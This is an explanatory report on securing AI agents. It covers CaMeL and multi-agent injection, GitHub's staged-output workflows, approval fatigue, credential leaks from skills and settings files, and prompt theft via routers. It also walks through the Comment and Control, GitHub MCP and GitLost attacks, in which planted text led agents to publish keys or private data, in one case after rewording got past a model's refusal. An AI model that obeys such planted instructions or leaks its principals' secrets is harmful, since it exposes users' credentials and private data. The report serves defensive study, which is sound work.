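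Labels can also disappear when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected three agents, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The lead agent and the database agent kept to their plans, but the lead agent included the summary in its instructions to the third agent, which sends messages. That agent's privileged model treated the text as a request from its user and added the email to its plan.

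The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests on five models, with 949 attempts per model, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with a separate copy of CaMeL for each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL.

The 12.9% average comes mostly from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, the rate was 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. Adding CaMeL to a recent model would therefore bring little improvement on this benchmark, although Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks, adapted to the target, might still succeed. The reason to use CaMeL with such a model is that its protection doesn't depend on how well the model resists an attack.

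### Proposing a change before making it

GitHub's Agentic Workflows enforce limits outside the model without asking it to write a complete plan. The agent reads and searches as usual, but it can only propose changes. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the stages, which for the issue-sorting agent would be:

1. The agent runs with read-only permissions. When it wants to comment, it calls a tool that saves the proposed comment in a file.
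2. After the agent finishes, a program removes any credentials it recognises from the output.
3. A second model, with no permission to write, looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. It can stop the whole run.
4. A separate job, which has permission to write comments, applies the remaining checks and posts the comment.

The fixed checks limit what kinds of changes the agent can make, how many, and what they can contain. The workflow's author lists the allowed kinds. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the default limits for a run include one comment, one new issue and five calls to add labels. So a hijacked agent can't flood the repository with comments. The content checks remove links to untrusted sites, among other things.

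The workflow's author can sometimes choose the target in advance too. When a workflow comments on an issue in Linear, a separate project-tracking service, the author specifies the issue beforehand, so a stranger's text can't redirect the comment. Only the job that posts the comment has the key.

None of these fixed checks would reliably stop the company's private code from appearing in the one permitted comment, because source code doesn't have to contain a link or a recognisable credential. The second model might detect the code, but GitHub doesn't require a person to review every comment before it's published.

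*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, by GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, describes an additional protection that limits what the agent reads. GitHub Next assigns each issue, comment or code change a trust level based on its author and on whether a maintainer, someone in charge of the repository, has approved it. An operator sets a minimum level, and the gateway removes anything below that level before it reaches the model.

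For sorting issues, GitHub Next suggests a minimum that excludes people with no history in the repository. That would block an attacker's new account, but also a customer reporting a bug for the first time. A maintainer can let the customer's report through by adding a label or an emoji reaction.

The same system also labels private data. Under its rules, an agent may write only to a destination that carries every secrecy label the agent carries. An agent that had read private code would carry that repository's label, and a public issue would not, so the rule would block the comment. But when GitHub Next described the system, the system only tracked these labels and did not yet use them to stop leaks.

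### Asking a person

A person can also approve each action. Claude Code originally asked its user before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as the number of requests grew. Willison had predicted in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" as quickly as possible.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had seen at least 50 requests. These results are better evidence that users are careless than a high approval rate is, because most ordinary requests are probably harmless.

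These testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison accepts that this is better than constant requests for approval but points out that the classifier still missed 11%.

Approval probably works better if people see fewer requests. Anthropic cut permission requests by 84% by running commands in a sandbox, where most no longer needed approval. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections surely have nothing to do with security, but they suggest that people read plans. CaMeL writes its whole plan before it reads any untrusted text, so a user could review it then.

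*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) distinguishes between approving the next use of a tool and approving one exact call. With the first kind of approval, an engineer lets the agent post its next comment without approving the text. The company could have the interpreter ask for approval only when its policy would block a comment, and show the engineer the full text and the private files it depends on.

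### Somebody has to write the policies

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users have to write and maintain CaMeL's security policies. Most users of an agent know much less about security than Willison, who is nervous about this requirement because he still doesn't fully understand AWS's permission system after two decades of working on application security.

Developers can do much of this work for them. GitHub supplies default limits and works out trust levels from information it already has, such as who wrote a comment. The company's rule for comments is one sentence long, and a program can check who can read a repository.

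But even a sensible rule can leave a gap. In a banking example in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, a list of approved payees stops an injection from paying the attacker's own account, but not from making a second payment to a company on the list. Limiting the number of payments could close this gap. *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that CaMeL judges each tool call separately, using only the call and the origin of its data. CaMeLoT adds temporal logic, a formal way to write rules about the order of events, and checks a plan against those rules before running it.

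A much simpler policy is to remove every tool that an injection could misuse, before the agent reads anything untrusted. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* calls this a fence. A fence would suit an agent that does its sensitive work first and reads outside text later. The issue-sorting agent starts by reading the stranger's issue, so a fence would leave it unable to search the private code.

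### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Some tasks are hard to plan before seeing the data. When an engineer looks for a bug, the result of one search often determines the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. They had turned off all security policies, so restrictions on where data could go did not contribute to this loss. Most failures came from committing to a plan too early.

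Operating a computer through its screen is harder still, because the agent must prepare for whatever might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such tasks contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. At a branch, the program's next step often depends on what it has just read. An attacker can't add a branch but may be able to influence which one the program takes, and more branches give the attacker more choices.

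Supporters can answer that the performance loss is shrinking as models improve. The two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost an average of 13.4 points on the same benchmark. Some failures may also be correct. Garby and colleagues cite a finding by the developers of another system, TypeGuard, that many AgentDojo tasks involve data flows that no secure policy would allow.

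The company also doesn't have to plan the whole job in advance. It could split the work between two agents so that neither has the full trifecta. One could search the private code freely and report only to engineers, while the other could post public replies without access to the code or the first agent's findings.

### False data that gives no instructions

An attacker can also mislead an agent without telling it to do anything. A stranger could report a crash that never happened, with invented details that point to the wrong part of the program. The agent might then mark the issue as urgent, and an engineer might waste a day on it. Labels recording that the report came from a stranger wouldn't prevent this, because the agent's job is to act on strangers' reports.

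The two successful attacks on Randori were of this kind. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Without endorsement, the agent could not have used the file to make a payment, so both the attack and the legitimate task would have failed. Garby and colleagues report that very similar failures remained in CaMeL and two other systems. They conclude that tracking data can't solve this problem, because someone has to judge whether the document is true.

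A policy can still limit the damage. The bank's customer could restrict payments to known payees, set a maximum amount, or confirm any payment whose details come from a file. The company can let its agent label issues based on what a stranger writes, since a maintainer can easily change a label. It can require an engineer's approval before the agent closes an issue or changes any code.

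## How often do secrets still enter the model's context?

Even developers who are careful not to paste passwords into prompts may need a broker, because a secret can also reach the model by accident through the output of an ordinary tool.

### How a debugging message becomes part of the prompt

Suppose the company's code search starts failing, and an engineer changes the search tool to print each request with its headers, which contain a token. The agent's harness returns that output to the model like any other tool result, so the token enters the model's context. On an ordinary server, the output would have gone to a log that few people open. This happens even though nobody pasted the token into the conversation and it was stored in an environment variable, where many developers would expect it to be.

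In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in skills, which are add-on packages of written instructions for an agent and scripts it can run. Many skills run directly on the user's computer, so their scripts can read its environment variables and configuration files. One Google Workspace skill printed both the user's access token and the longer-lived refresh token.

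The researchers took a snapshot of SkillsMP, a marketplace with 170,226 skills, in February 2026 and drew a random sample of 17,022. They then narrowed it down:

1. They searched the instructions and code for signs of credentials, and checked whether the code passed any of them to a print statement, a file or the network. This left 3,156 skills.
2. They ran each of these in an isolated container with Claude Code and fake credentials, marked so that any leak could be traced. Each skill had three ordinary runs and three in which the material it processed contained planted instructions to reveal a key.
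3. They kept the 1,427 skills that seemed to expose a credential in at least two ordinary runs or at least one attacked run.
4. Three researchers compared each skill's behaviour with its description, to judge whether it had declared and needed that use of the credential.

Confirmed leaks appeared in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. The leak was deliberate in 83 of these and careless in the other 437. The careless skills had 1,371 issues, of which 1,007 (73.5%) involved printing or logging. Most of the rest were credentials written directly into the code.

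The 73.5% is a share of issues, not skills. Printing and logging issues affected 352 skills, or 2.1% of the sample. Of the 437 careless skills, 237 leaked the credential in at least one attacked run but in no more than one of the three ordinary runs. So at most 200 careless skills, or 1.2% of the sample, leaked consistently in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues write that 466 of the 520 skills leak during normal execution. That is hard to reconcile with their test results, in which only 283 skills, including the malicious ones, leaked in two or more ordinary runs.

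### A second count finds far fewer leaks

In November, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) reported in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* that such leaks are rare. They examined all 48,682 skills in ClawHub, another marketplace, with a program that traces data through code without running it. The program flagged 2,511 (5.16%) in which a credential might reach a print statement.

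Most of these were false alarms. In 433 of the flagged skills, the lines around the print statement contained further evidence of a credential. The researchers checked all 433 by hand and found that only 22 printed a real secret. The others printed harmless things such as a server's address, a credential's name or a preview with most characters hidden.

Another 2,075 flagged skills had no such evidence nearby. A random sample of 100 contained six real leaks, which suggests about 125 in the whole group. In five of the six, the program read the secret in a different function or file, so a search near the print statement could not have found it. Adding the 22 confirmed leaks gives a total of about 147, or 0.3% of all the skills. Because the sample contained only six leaks, the true total could plausibly be between 80 and 280.

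| | Chen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Skills examined | 17,022 from SkillsMP | 48,682 from ClawHub |
| How they found leaks | Ran suspicious skills with fake credentials, then reviewed them | Traced data through the code, then reviewed flagged cases |
| What counted as a leak | A credential exposed in a way the skill hadn't declared or didn't need | A real secret value in printed output |
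| Headline figure | 73.5% of issues | 5.16% of skills flagged |
| Skills with a printing leak | 352 (2.1%) | About 147 (0.3%) |

One headline figure is a share of confirmed issues and the other is a share of skills that still needed checking, so they don't contradict each other. The figures in the last row are more comparable, and they differ by a factor of seven.

Part of that difference comes from what counted as a leak. Without the skills that leaked mainly under attack, the SkillsMP rate is at most 1.2%, about four times the ClawHub rate. Running a skill also reveals secrets that appear only at run time, such as a token a service has just issued. More than half of the ClawHub skills contain no code, so they have no scripts that could print anything. Among those with code, the estimated rate is 0.7%. The marketplaces themselves may also differ.

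A reasonable estimate is that 0.3% to 1.2% of skills print a secret in ordinary use. A user who installed 20 skills at random would have a 6% to 21% chance of getting at least one of these. Real users don't choose at random, so their risk also depends on whether the most popular skills print secrets. Both studies found skills that could put a secret into a model's context, but neither observed this happening with a real user's secret.

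### Passwords saved in approved commands

Some evidence involves real secrets. When a user approves a shell command in Claude Code with "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves the permission in a settings file in the project's folder. If the permission covers one exact command, the file records the whole command, including any password. Since the model normally writes the command, the password must already have been in its context.

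Apiiro, an application security company, found 104,185 public copies of this file on GitHub, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. Of these, 1,122 (1.1%) contained at least one real secret. They held 1,379 secrets in total, including 379 database passwords and 43 logins for public servers. Apiiro's larger total of 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories also counts those found in older versions of the file, saved chat transcripts, and a separate settings file that teams share on purpose. Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets still worked, although one organisation confirmed that its key had been live.

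An earlier search found a higher rate. In April, the security company Lakera examined about 46,500 packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. According to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), 428 packages included the settings file, and 33 of those files (7.7%) contained live credentials.

Neither rate applies to developers in general, because both searches covered only people who had published a file meant to stay private. Those people may be less careful than most. But the searches missed every secret that entered a model's context without ending up in a published file.

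Cherny, who heads Claude Code, replied that the program sets Git to ignore the file when creating it, so people must have created the exposed copies by hand and checked them in. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude had co-written the commit (a saved set of changes) that altered the file in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*. The ignore setting also applies only on the computer where it was made, so it doesn't protect a copy of the project on another machine.

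People who know the risks make this mistake too. A developer writing on the blog of ironPeak, a security firm, describes approving commands after glancing at them for half a second, and later finding a file containing secrets in a repository. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lost an API key after an attacker asked a researcher's exposed agent for it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*.

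Using an agent may also make leaks into public code more common. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits and reports that developers who write commits with Claude Code leak secrets at twice the baseline rate. But those developers may differ from others in experience or in the kind of software they write, so the agent isn't necessarily the cause.

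### When instructions lead the agent to a secret

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes two incidents that NordLayer, a network security company, observed with its monitoring product. In one, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed changes. The project's instructions told the assistant to get a GitLab token from a configuration file that also held production passwords and a token for the company's human resources system. The assistant read the whole file in ten separate sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an outside AI service.

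When the assistant later worked in a fresh copy of the project that didn't have the file, it printed all the environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. It then recognised the mistake and advised replacing the credentials. The problem was the written instructions. Someone had decided that the agent should fetch its own token, so every session that followed them was likely to repeat the leak.

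In the second incident, the company had apparently taken some care. An employee wanted an assistant to find information in Confluence, the company's internal documentation system, but the assistant couldn't read the pages through the approved MCP connection. The employee asked whether a new API token provided another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it did.

A broker on the approved connection would not have prevented this, because the employee bypassed that connection. The company could have stopped staff from creating such tokens, or given the assistant approved access to the pages it needed. TechRadar recommends providing approved access, since people tend to work around restrictions that get in the way of their jobs.

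These are two incidents selected by a company that sells monitoring, so they can't show how often such things happen.

### Where a secret goes once it is in a prompt

A secret in the model's context may reach several companies, which makes it less safe than if only the model's provider received it. Some developers use a router, a service that offers many models through one account and forwards each request to a hosting company. That company may resell another company's service.

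HD Moore, chief research officer at the cybersecurity company Dragos, tested what happens to prompts in transit. From July to November 2026, his team sent nearly two million prompts containing traceable fake secrets. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* says each prompt carried a unique web address, a fake login and a working key to an empty AWS account. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, each secret went to one provider in one request. If anyone used a secret, Moore knew which prompt they had seen and which route that prompt had taken.

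Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports signs of a break-in at at least three hosting providers. In the most serious case, attackers stole a couple of hundred AWS keys, tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. They searched storage and secret stores and tried to add their own users so they could get back in later. Some of the stolen prompts had been rejected before any model ran, which suggested to Moore that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived.

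Other prompts leaked without a break-in. Some resellers could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools. Systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret web addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October, including about two thirds of those marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", settings meant to stop a provider from storing prompts. Opening a web address is much less serious than using a stolen key, and an automated program may have done it, but some system still processed the text after the customer had asked for no record of it.

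Two hundred keys from two million prompts is one in 10,000, but a user can't treat that as the chance that a secret they send will be stolen. The thefts were concentrated at a few providers, so the risk depends heavily on the route. Moore could detect only the secrets that someone tried to use, so the count misses any key that a thief copied and saved for later. Each call also includes the earlier tool results, so a token printed once may go out again with each of the next 100 calls, and a router may spread those calls across several companies.

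In response to the experiment, OpenRouter, the router that carried the test prompts, removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (the addresses that accept requests for particular models), some of them as a precaution. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* name the providers as Together AI, Phala and Novita. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named the three, although those companies had published their own disclosures.

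According to ENTER.CO, Together AI said that an AI coding agent had exposed one of the company's repository credentials on GitHub, and that an outsider had used it to download stored samples of customers' prompts. The leak therefore exposed any secrets that customers' agents had put in those prompts.

Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* notes that the experiment doesn't show that all providers disclose prompts. Moore recommends self-hosting models where possible and otherwise dealing directly with a major provider. A company that already deals directly with a major provider is less exposed to these leaks, but any secret in its prompts still leaves its control.

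### What redaction and secret scanning miss

Both skill studies recommend removing credentials from printed output before the model reads it. A redaction program can do this by searching for known secrets or for text that looks like a secret.

Prismor, a security vendor, describes a tool of the first kind. The model writes a command with a placeholder, and the tool inserts the real secret just before the command runs. If the command prints the secret, a filter replaces it with the placeholder before the output reaches the model or the logs. Because the filter matches the secret's exact text, it can catch even a password that looks like an everyday word. Prismor found no leaks in its tests of ordinary use.

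But it can only remove secrets that somebody has registered with it, so it would miss a token that a service had just issued. It would also miss a registered secret that a program had encoded or split across two lines. In the first NordLayer incident, it would have protected the other passwords in the configuration file only if someone had registered each of them.

Scanners that look for patterns don't need a list, but they depend on secrets having a recognisable form. Many API keys start with a fixed prefix or consist of a long random string, while a database password can be any word. Apiiro ran two popular scanners on the 1,122 settings files with secrets. Gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed 215 (19%). Their results overlapped on only 300 files, so using both finds many more than using either alone. The miss rate could be higher than 19%, because Apiiro counted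 only files in which it had found a secret itself.

A language model can use context better than pattern matching can, but it also misses secrets. When Li and colleagues used one to review their 433 suspicious skills, 81% to 89% of those it marked as leaks were real, but it missed five or six of the 22 real leaks. The model reviewed source code rather than live output, so its accuracy as a redaction filter could differ.

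The timing of the check also matters. GitGuardian's *Secret scanning for AI coding tools* (2026) describes a scanner that blocks secrets in a user's prompt before they reach the model and checks file reads and commands before they run. That might have stopped NordLayer's coding assistant from reading the configuration file. But if a secret appears in a tool's output, the scanner only sends the user a desktop notification, so the model may already have read a token printed during debugging by the time the user is warned.

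Repository checks run even later, after the model has already seen a secret, so they can only keep it out of shared code. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* recommends rejecting any upload of the settings file, whatever it contains. This blocks passwords that pattern matching would miss, but the rule checks only newly added files, so a team must first remove any copies already in the repository. GitLab can also scan the contents of every upload, which works for tokens in known formats.

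After a leaked secret is found, its owner still has to revoke it. GitHub had to work through a backlog of 20,000 secret-scanning alerts in its own repositories. Deleting a secret from the current version of a file leaves it in older versions and in other people's copies. Chen and colleagues found that credentials removed from 107 repositories were still present in more than 50 independent copies. The owner also has to revoke any credential that was in a prompt sent to an outside company.

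Redaction is worth having, especially for secrets that no broker can handle, but it must recognise a secret every time one appears. Placeholders avoid this problem because printing one doesn't reveal the secret.

### Counting leaks in real sessions

The existing studies count skills, files and stolen keys. To find out how common real leaks are, researchers would need to count the agent sessions in which a working credential enters the model's context. They could recruit a random sample of an agent's users and, with their consent, run a small program on each user's computer:

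1. At the start of a session, the program lists the credentials that the agent could read. The list never leaves the computer.
2. It checks every request to the model for those credentials, including common encodings of them.
3. When it finds one, it records the type of credential and how it got there, such as a pasted message, a file or printed output, but not the credential itself.
4. It checks with the issuing service whether the credential still works.
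5. Users review a random sample of their own sessions for secrets that weren't on the list.

If 1% of sessions contained a leak, about 9,500 independent sessions would be enough to estimate the rate to within 0.2 percentage points. But sessions by the same person aren't independent. For example, NordLayer's coding assistant leaked the same file in ten sessions for one engineer. The researchers would therefore need more than 9,500 sessions, from many different users, and should report the share of users affected as well as the share of sessions.

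## Which does more harm: stolen credentials or misused permissions?

An attacker who tricks an agent can try to steal its credentials or misuse the permissions they grant. Theft gives the attacker a copy of a key or token, whereas misuse leaves the credential in place and has the agent use it on the attacker's behalf. People who want to hide credentials from agents are mostly worried about theft, while those who want to check each action are mostly worried about misuse, which a credential broker doesn't prevent.

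Researchers have demonstrated both credential theft and misuse of permissions in attacks on agents that work with GitHub. The attacks all begin with text that a stranger could post there, so the results depend mainly on which credentials each agent held and what it could do.

### Three agents that published their own keys

*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes an attack that made three companies' agents publish credentials on GitHub. Guan, a security engineer, worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The name "Comment and Control" plays on "command and control", the servers attackers normally use to direct hijacked machines. This attack needed no such server because both the instructions and the stolen credentials passed through GitHub.

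All three products run on GitHub Actions. Claude Code Security Review looks for weaknesses in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Gemini CLI Action responds to issues, and Copilot Agent writes code to resolve them. Each agent read outside text on a machine that also held credentials, and had tools that could reach those credentials. The instructions planted in that text got each agent to collect credentials and include them in its ordinary output.

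| Product | Where the credentials appeared | Bounty | The vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | A review comment and the job's log | $100 | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | A public comment on the issue | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the system prompt |
| Copilot Agent | A file in a pull request | $500 | Called it a known limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions |

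According to Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, Anthropic received the report in October 2025 and asked whether the method could also steal more sensitive data. Guan showed that it could, and the company raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. Its documentation now warns that the tool isn't hardened against prompt injection and should review only trusted pull requests. This advice is clear, but it rules out code from people the project doesn't know, where a security reviewer is most useful.

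Guan thinks the fixes are too narrow. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, he believes Google's new instructions leave the underlying risk unchanged because the agent still has the same tools. He expected the attack on Anthropic's product to work again with different text, though he had not attempted a full bypass of the fix.

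Copilot Agent had the most protection. GitHub had added a filter that removed credentials from the agent's command shell, a scanner that looked for secrets in code the agent was about to publish, and a firewall. The attacker still got four credentials. The filter left copies of the credentials elsewhere within the agent's reach, the scanner recognised tokens only in their usual form, and the firewall had to allow traffic to GitHub, where the agent publishes its work.

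GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. It reopened the report after Guan showed that the product contained a filter meant to prevent this exposure. GitHub then described the exposure as "a previously identified architectural limitation". That description seems fair, since the filter and the scanner were both meant to stop leaks of secrets that the agent's machine did not need to hold.

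None of the three companies published a security advisory or requested a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* points out that companies' vulnerability scanners won't flag a flaw that has no CVE. Some customers deliberately keep such tools on one version and may never learn that it is vulnerable.

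Not every project that used these products was exposed. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs triggered by pull requests from forks, although some projects override this. For Copilot Agent, someone on the project first had to assign the issue to the agent. That person was unlikely to notice the attack, because GitHub's normal view of the issue did not show the planted instructions.

In June, Microsoft (2026) described a related weakness in another product, Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action. Microsoft explained that GitHub Actions was designed for deterministic automation, while an agent can treat ordinary language as instructions.

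### Private data in a public pull request

Almost a year before Guan's disclosure, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs showed in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) that an attacker did not need the credential. In their demonstration, a user had connected Claude Desktop, through GitHub's official MCP server, to a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones. The user asked the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4, to look at the open issues in the public repository.

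One issue contained planted instructions. The agent followed them, read the private repositories and opened a public pull request that included the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. The attacker never obtained the user's token. This was a demonstration account, so no real person's data leaked.

Invariant Labs maintains that the server's code had no flaw and that GitHub could not fix the problem by changing it. Each tool worked as intended, and the harm came from the order in which the agent used them. akhilesharora's *Exfil through an approved tool* adds that a list of approved tools would not have helped, because the user had approved every tool involved. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

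The researchers recommended limiting agents to one repository per session, a rule their company's software could enforce. Willison wrote in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that he didn't know the best fix.

In August 2025, GitHub added secret scanning to the MCP server but cautioned that the feature "won't stop non-secret data leaks" (GitHub, 2025). A salary is private but isn't a credential, so the scanner would have found nothing in the demonstration's pull request.

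### GitLost: a leak from an agent that held no secrets

GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which entered preview in February 2026, keep credentials out of the agent's container and require the agent to propose changes instead of making them. In July, Noma Security disclosed GitLost, an attack that got an agent with these protections to publish a private file.

mcp.directory's *GitLost* gives the workflow's configuration. The workflow started when someone assigned an issue, and it could post one comment. A token in the tool gateway, outside the agent's container, also let it read other repositories in the organisation, including a private one. Noma wrote an issue that looked like a routine message from a colleague, with a request for the private file among its questions. The agent fetched the file through the gateway and proposed a reply that quoted it. A separate job then posted the reply in public.

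The file was a README, the page that introduces a project, and contained only a few words. Noma used its own repositories. The token was read-only, so the attacker could not have changed the private repository but could have asked for any other file the token covered.

The gateway checked which repositories the agent could read, and the posting job checked what kind of change it could make. The comment passed the posting job's check because comments were allowed. mcp.directory points out that neither the gateway nor the posting job compared the comment's text with the private file.

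Reports disagree about which safeguard the attack bypassed. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the agent's model refused the planted request on its own, then obeyed after a small wording change made it look like part of the existing task. mcp.directory attributes the failure to the separate check that scans proposed output. Both may have failed, since the comment could not have appeared if either had stopped it. The configuration specified Claude Opus 4.6, which was no longer Anthropic's newest model, so a current one might resist the same text better.

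### A flaw in GitHub's product or a careless setup?

SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* presented GitLost as a serious flaw in the product, while Expert Insights put "misconfigured" in its headline. Developers also disagreed about whether the product or its configuration was at fault.

The case for blaming the configuration rests on GitHub's defaults. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* explains that an agent can normally read only its own repository and public ones. Somebody has to create another token before the agent can read other private repositories. Commenters on Noma's demonstration objected that the researchers had created such a token themselves and given it to an agent that answered public questions. One quoted GitHub's advice to grant access to as few repositories as possible.

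But the defaults are less restrictive once somebody adds that token. An operator can limit the agent to chosen repositories, but if the operator leaves that setting out, the agent can access everything the token allows. A company that reuses an existing token to share one private repository may therefore share all its private repositories.

mcp.directory also answers the commenters directly. A demonstration has to create the conditions it is testing, and the useful question is how many real organisations have created them too. The site guesses that some have, because one token for a whole organisation is more convenient than a token for each repository, but it has no count.

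It is also unclear whether a stranger could have repeated the attack. By default, GitHub filters public repositories so that the agent doesn't see content below a set level of trust. mcp.directory lists this filter among the defences that GitLost got past. But Noma owned the repositories and assigned the issue. If the issue also came from an account that the repository trusted, the filter would have let it through, but might have kept the same issue from reaching the model if it came from an unknown account.

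If a company never meant its agent to read private code, the configuration is clearly the mistake. The issue-sorting agent is a harder case, because reading private code is part of its job. Even an operator who followed GitHub's advice would need a rule that limits where the agent may write based on what it has read, and the version Noma tested didn't enforce one.

Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), argues that a private repository was a boundary within an organisation, never a security boundary, and that it held as long as every reader of the code was a human employee.

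### How GitHub responded to GitLost

GitHub seems to have made no public statement about GitLost. Noma reported the problem to GitHub before publishing and proposed that the documentation warn about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub had not added the warning and had not answered questions from The Register, a technology news site. Callahan (2026), in *GitLost*, an article on a machine-written news site, reports that GitHub later updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration. This could be true, since the article appeared later, but it is weak evidence.

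In March, GitHub warned that a hijacked agent could hide secrets in public issues, pull requests and comments. So it knew about the route that GitLost later used, but its example concerned credentials.

GitHub now introduces Agentic Workflows with an explanation of the lethal trifecta and six layers of defence that "prevent agents from leaking private data". In the accompanying diagram, private data means "secrets and credentials", which doesn't include Noma's README. The page also describes only the default setup, and GitHub advises customers to review custom integrations separately. GitLost doesn't contradict GitHub's claim when it is read this narrowly, but a customer with private source code could easily read it as a broader promise.

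### Would the four measures have stopped these attacks?

The four approaches would have affected these attacks differently. The entries below are judgements based on how each product worked, because nobody appears to have rerun all three attacks with each approach in place.

| Measure | Comment and Control | GitHub MCP attack | GitLost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the model | Reduced: a more resistant model would obey less often | Reduced: newer models resist more planted text | Reduced: the outcome depended on the wording |
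| Keep credentials where the agent can't read them | Prevented: the agent would have had no keys to publish | No difference: the attacker never took the token | No difference: GitHub already did this |
| Give each credential little power | Reduced: the keys would still leak, but a thief could do less with them | Prevented, if the token covered only the public repository | Prevented, if the token covered only the workflow's own repository |
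| Authorise actions outside the model | Reduced: a reviewer can work without a command shell, but a coding agent usually can't | Prevented by a limit of one repository per session | Prevented by a rule on where private text may go; staged writes alone made no difference |

Relying on the model is rated "reduced" at best, because whether it works depends on how the attacker words the attack. However, it is the only measure that would have helped against all three attacks without changing the agent's permissions.

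The table's clearest result is for hiding credentials. In Comment and Control, this would have kept the attacker from getting the four credentials, though the attacker could still have misused Copilot Agent's permission to propose code. Hiding credentials did not help against GitLost.

Narrow tokens do well in the table partly because the legitimate task in each demonstration didn't require private access. The user who asked about open issues in a public repository didn't need the agent to read anything else. For the issue-sorting agent, a narrow token would only reduce the loss, and a limit of one repository per session would stop it from diagnosing bugs.

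The secrecy rule GitHub Next designed would stop the leak without cutting off the agent's access to the code, but it would also block legitimate public diagnoses.

The kind of authorisation therefore matters a great deal. In GitLost, ordinary code outside the model approved the comment after checking the type of action. Such a check gives little protection when the danger lies in the action's content.

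### What a thief can do that a hijacked agent can't

Stealing credentials through prompt injection usually starts with misusing a permission. In Comment and Control, the agents delivered the keys by using their permission to post on GitHub. The attacker then had a copy of the credentials in addition to everything that a misuse offers.

Stealing a bearer token gives an attacker at least as much use of it as hijacking the agent that uses it, if the token works outside the agent. A thief can make every request the token permits, while the agent's tools may allow only some of them. With GitLost's token, a thief could have copied every private repository it covered without going through a model. But an agent may have several credentials, so an attacker who hijacks it can sometimes do more than one who steals a single credential.

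The thief can also act later, even if the company has shut the agent down and deleted the malicious issue. Until somebody revokes the token or it expires, the thief can save it for a weekend, sell it, or try it again after the company adds more repositories.

Requests from the thief's own computer don't appear in the logs of the harness or the broker, though the service that receives them may log them. Lyons reports that an attacker in Comment and Control could also clean up the pull request afterwards, which might remove the visible evidence.

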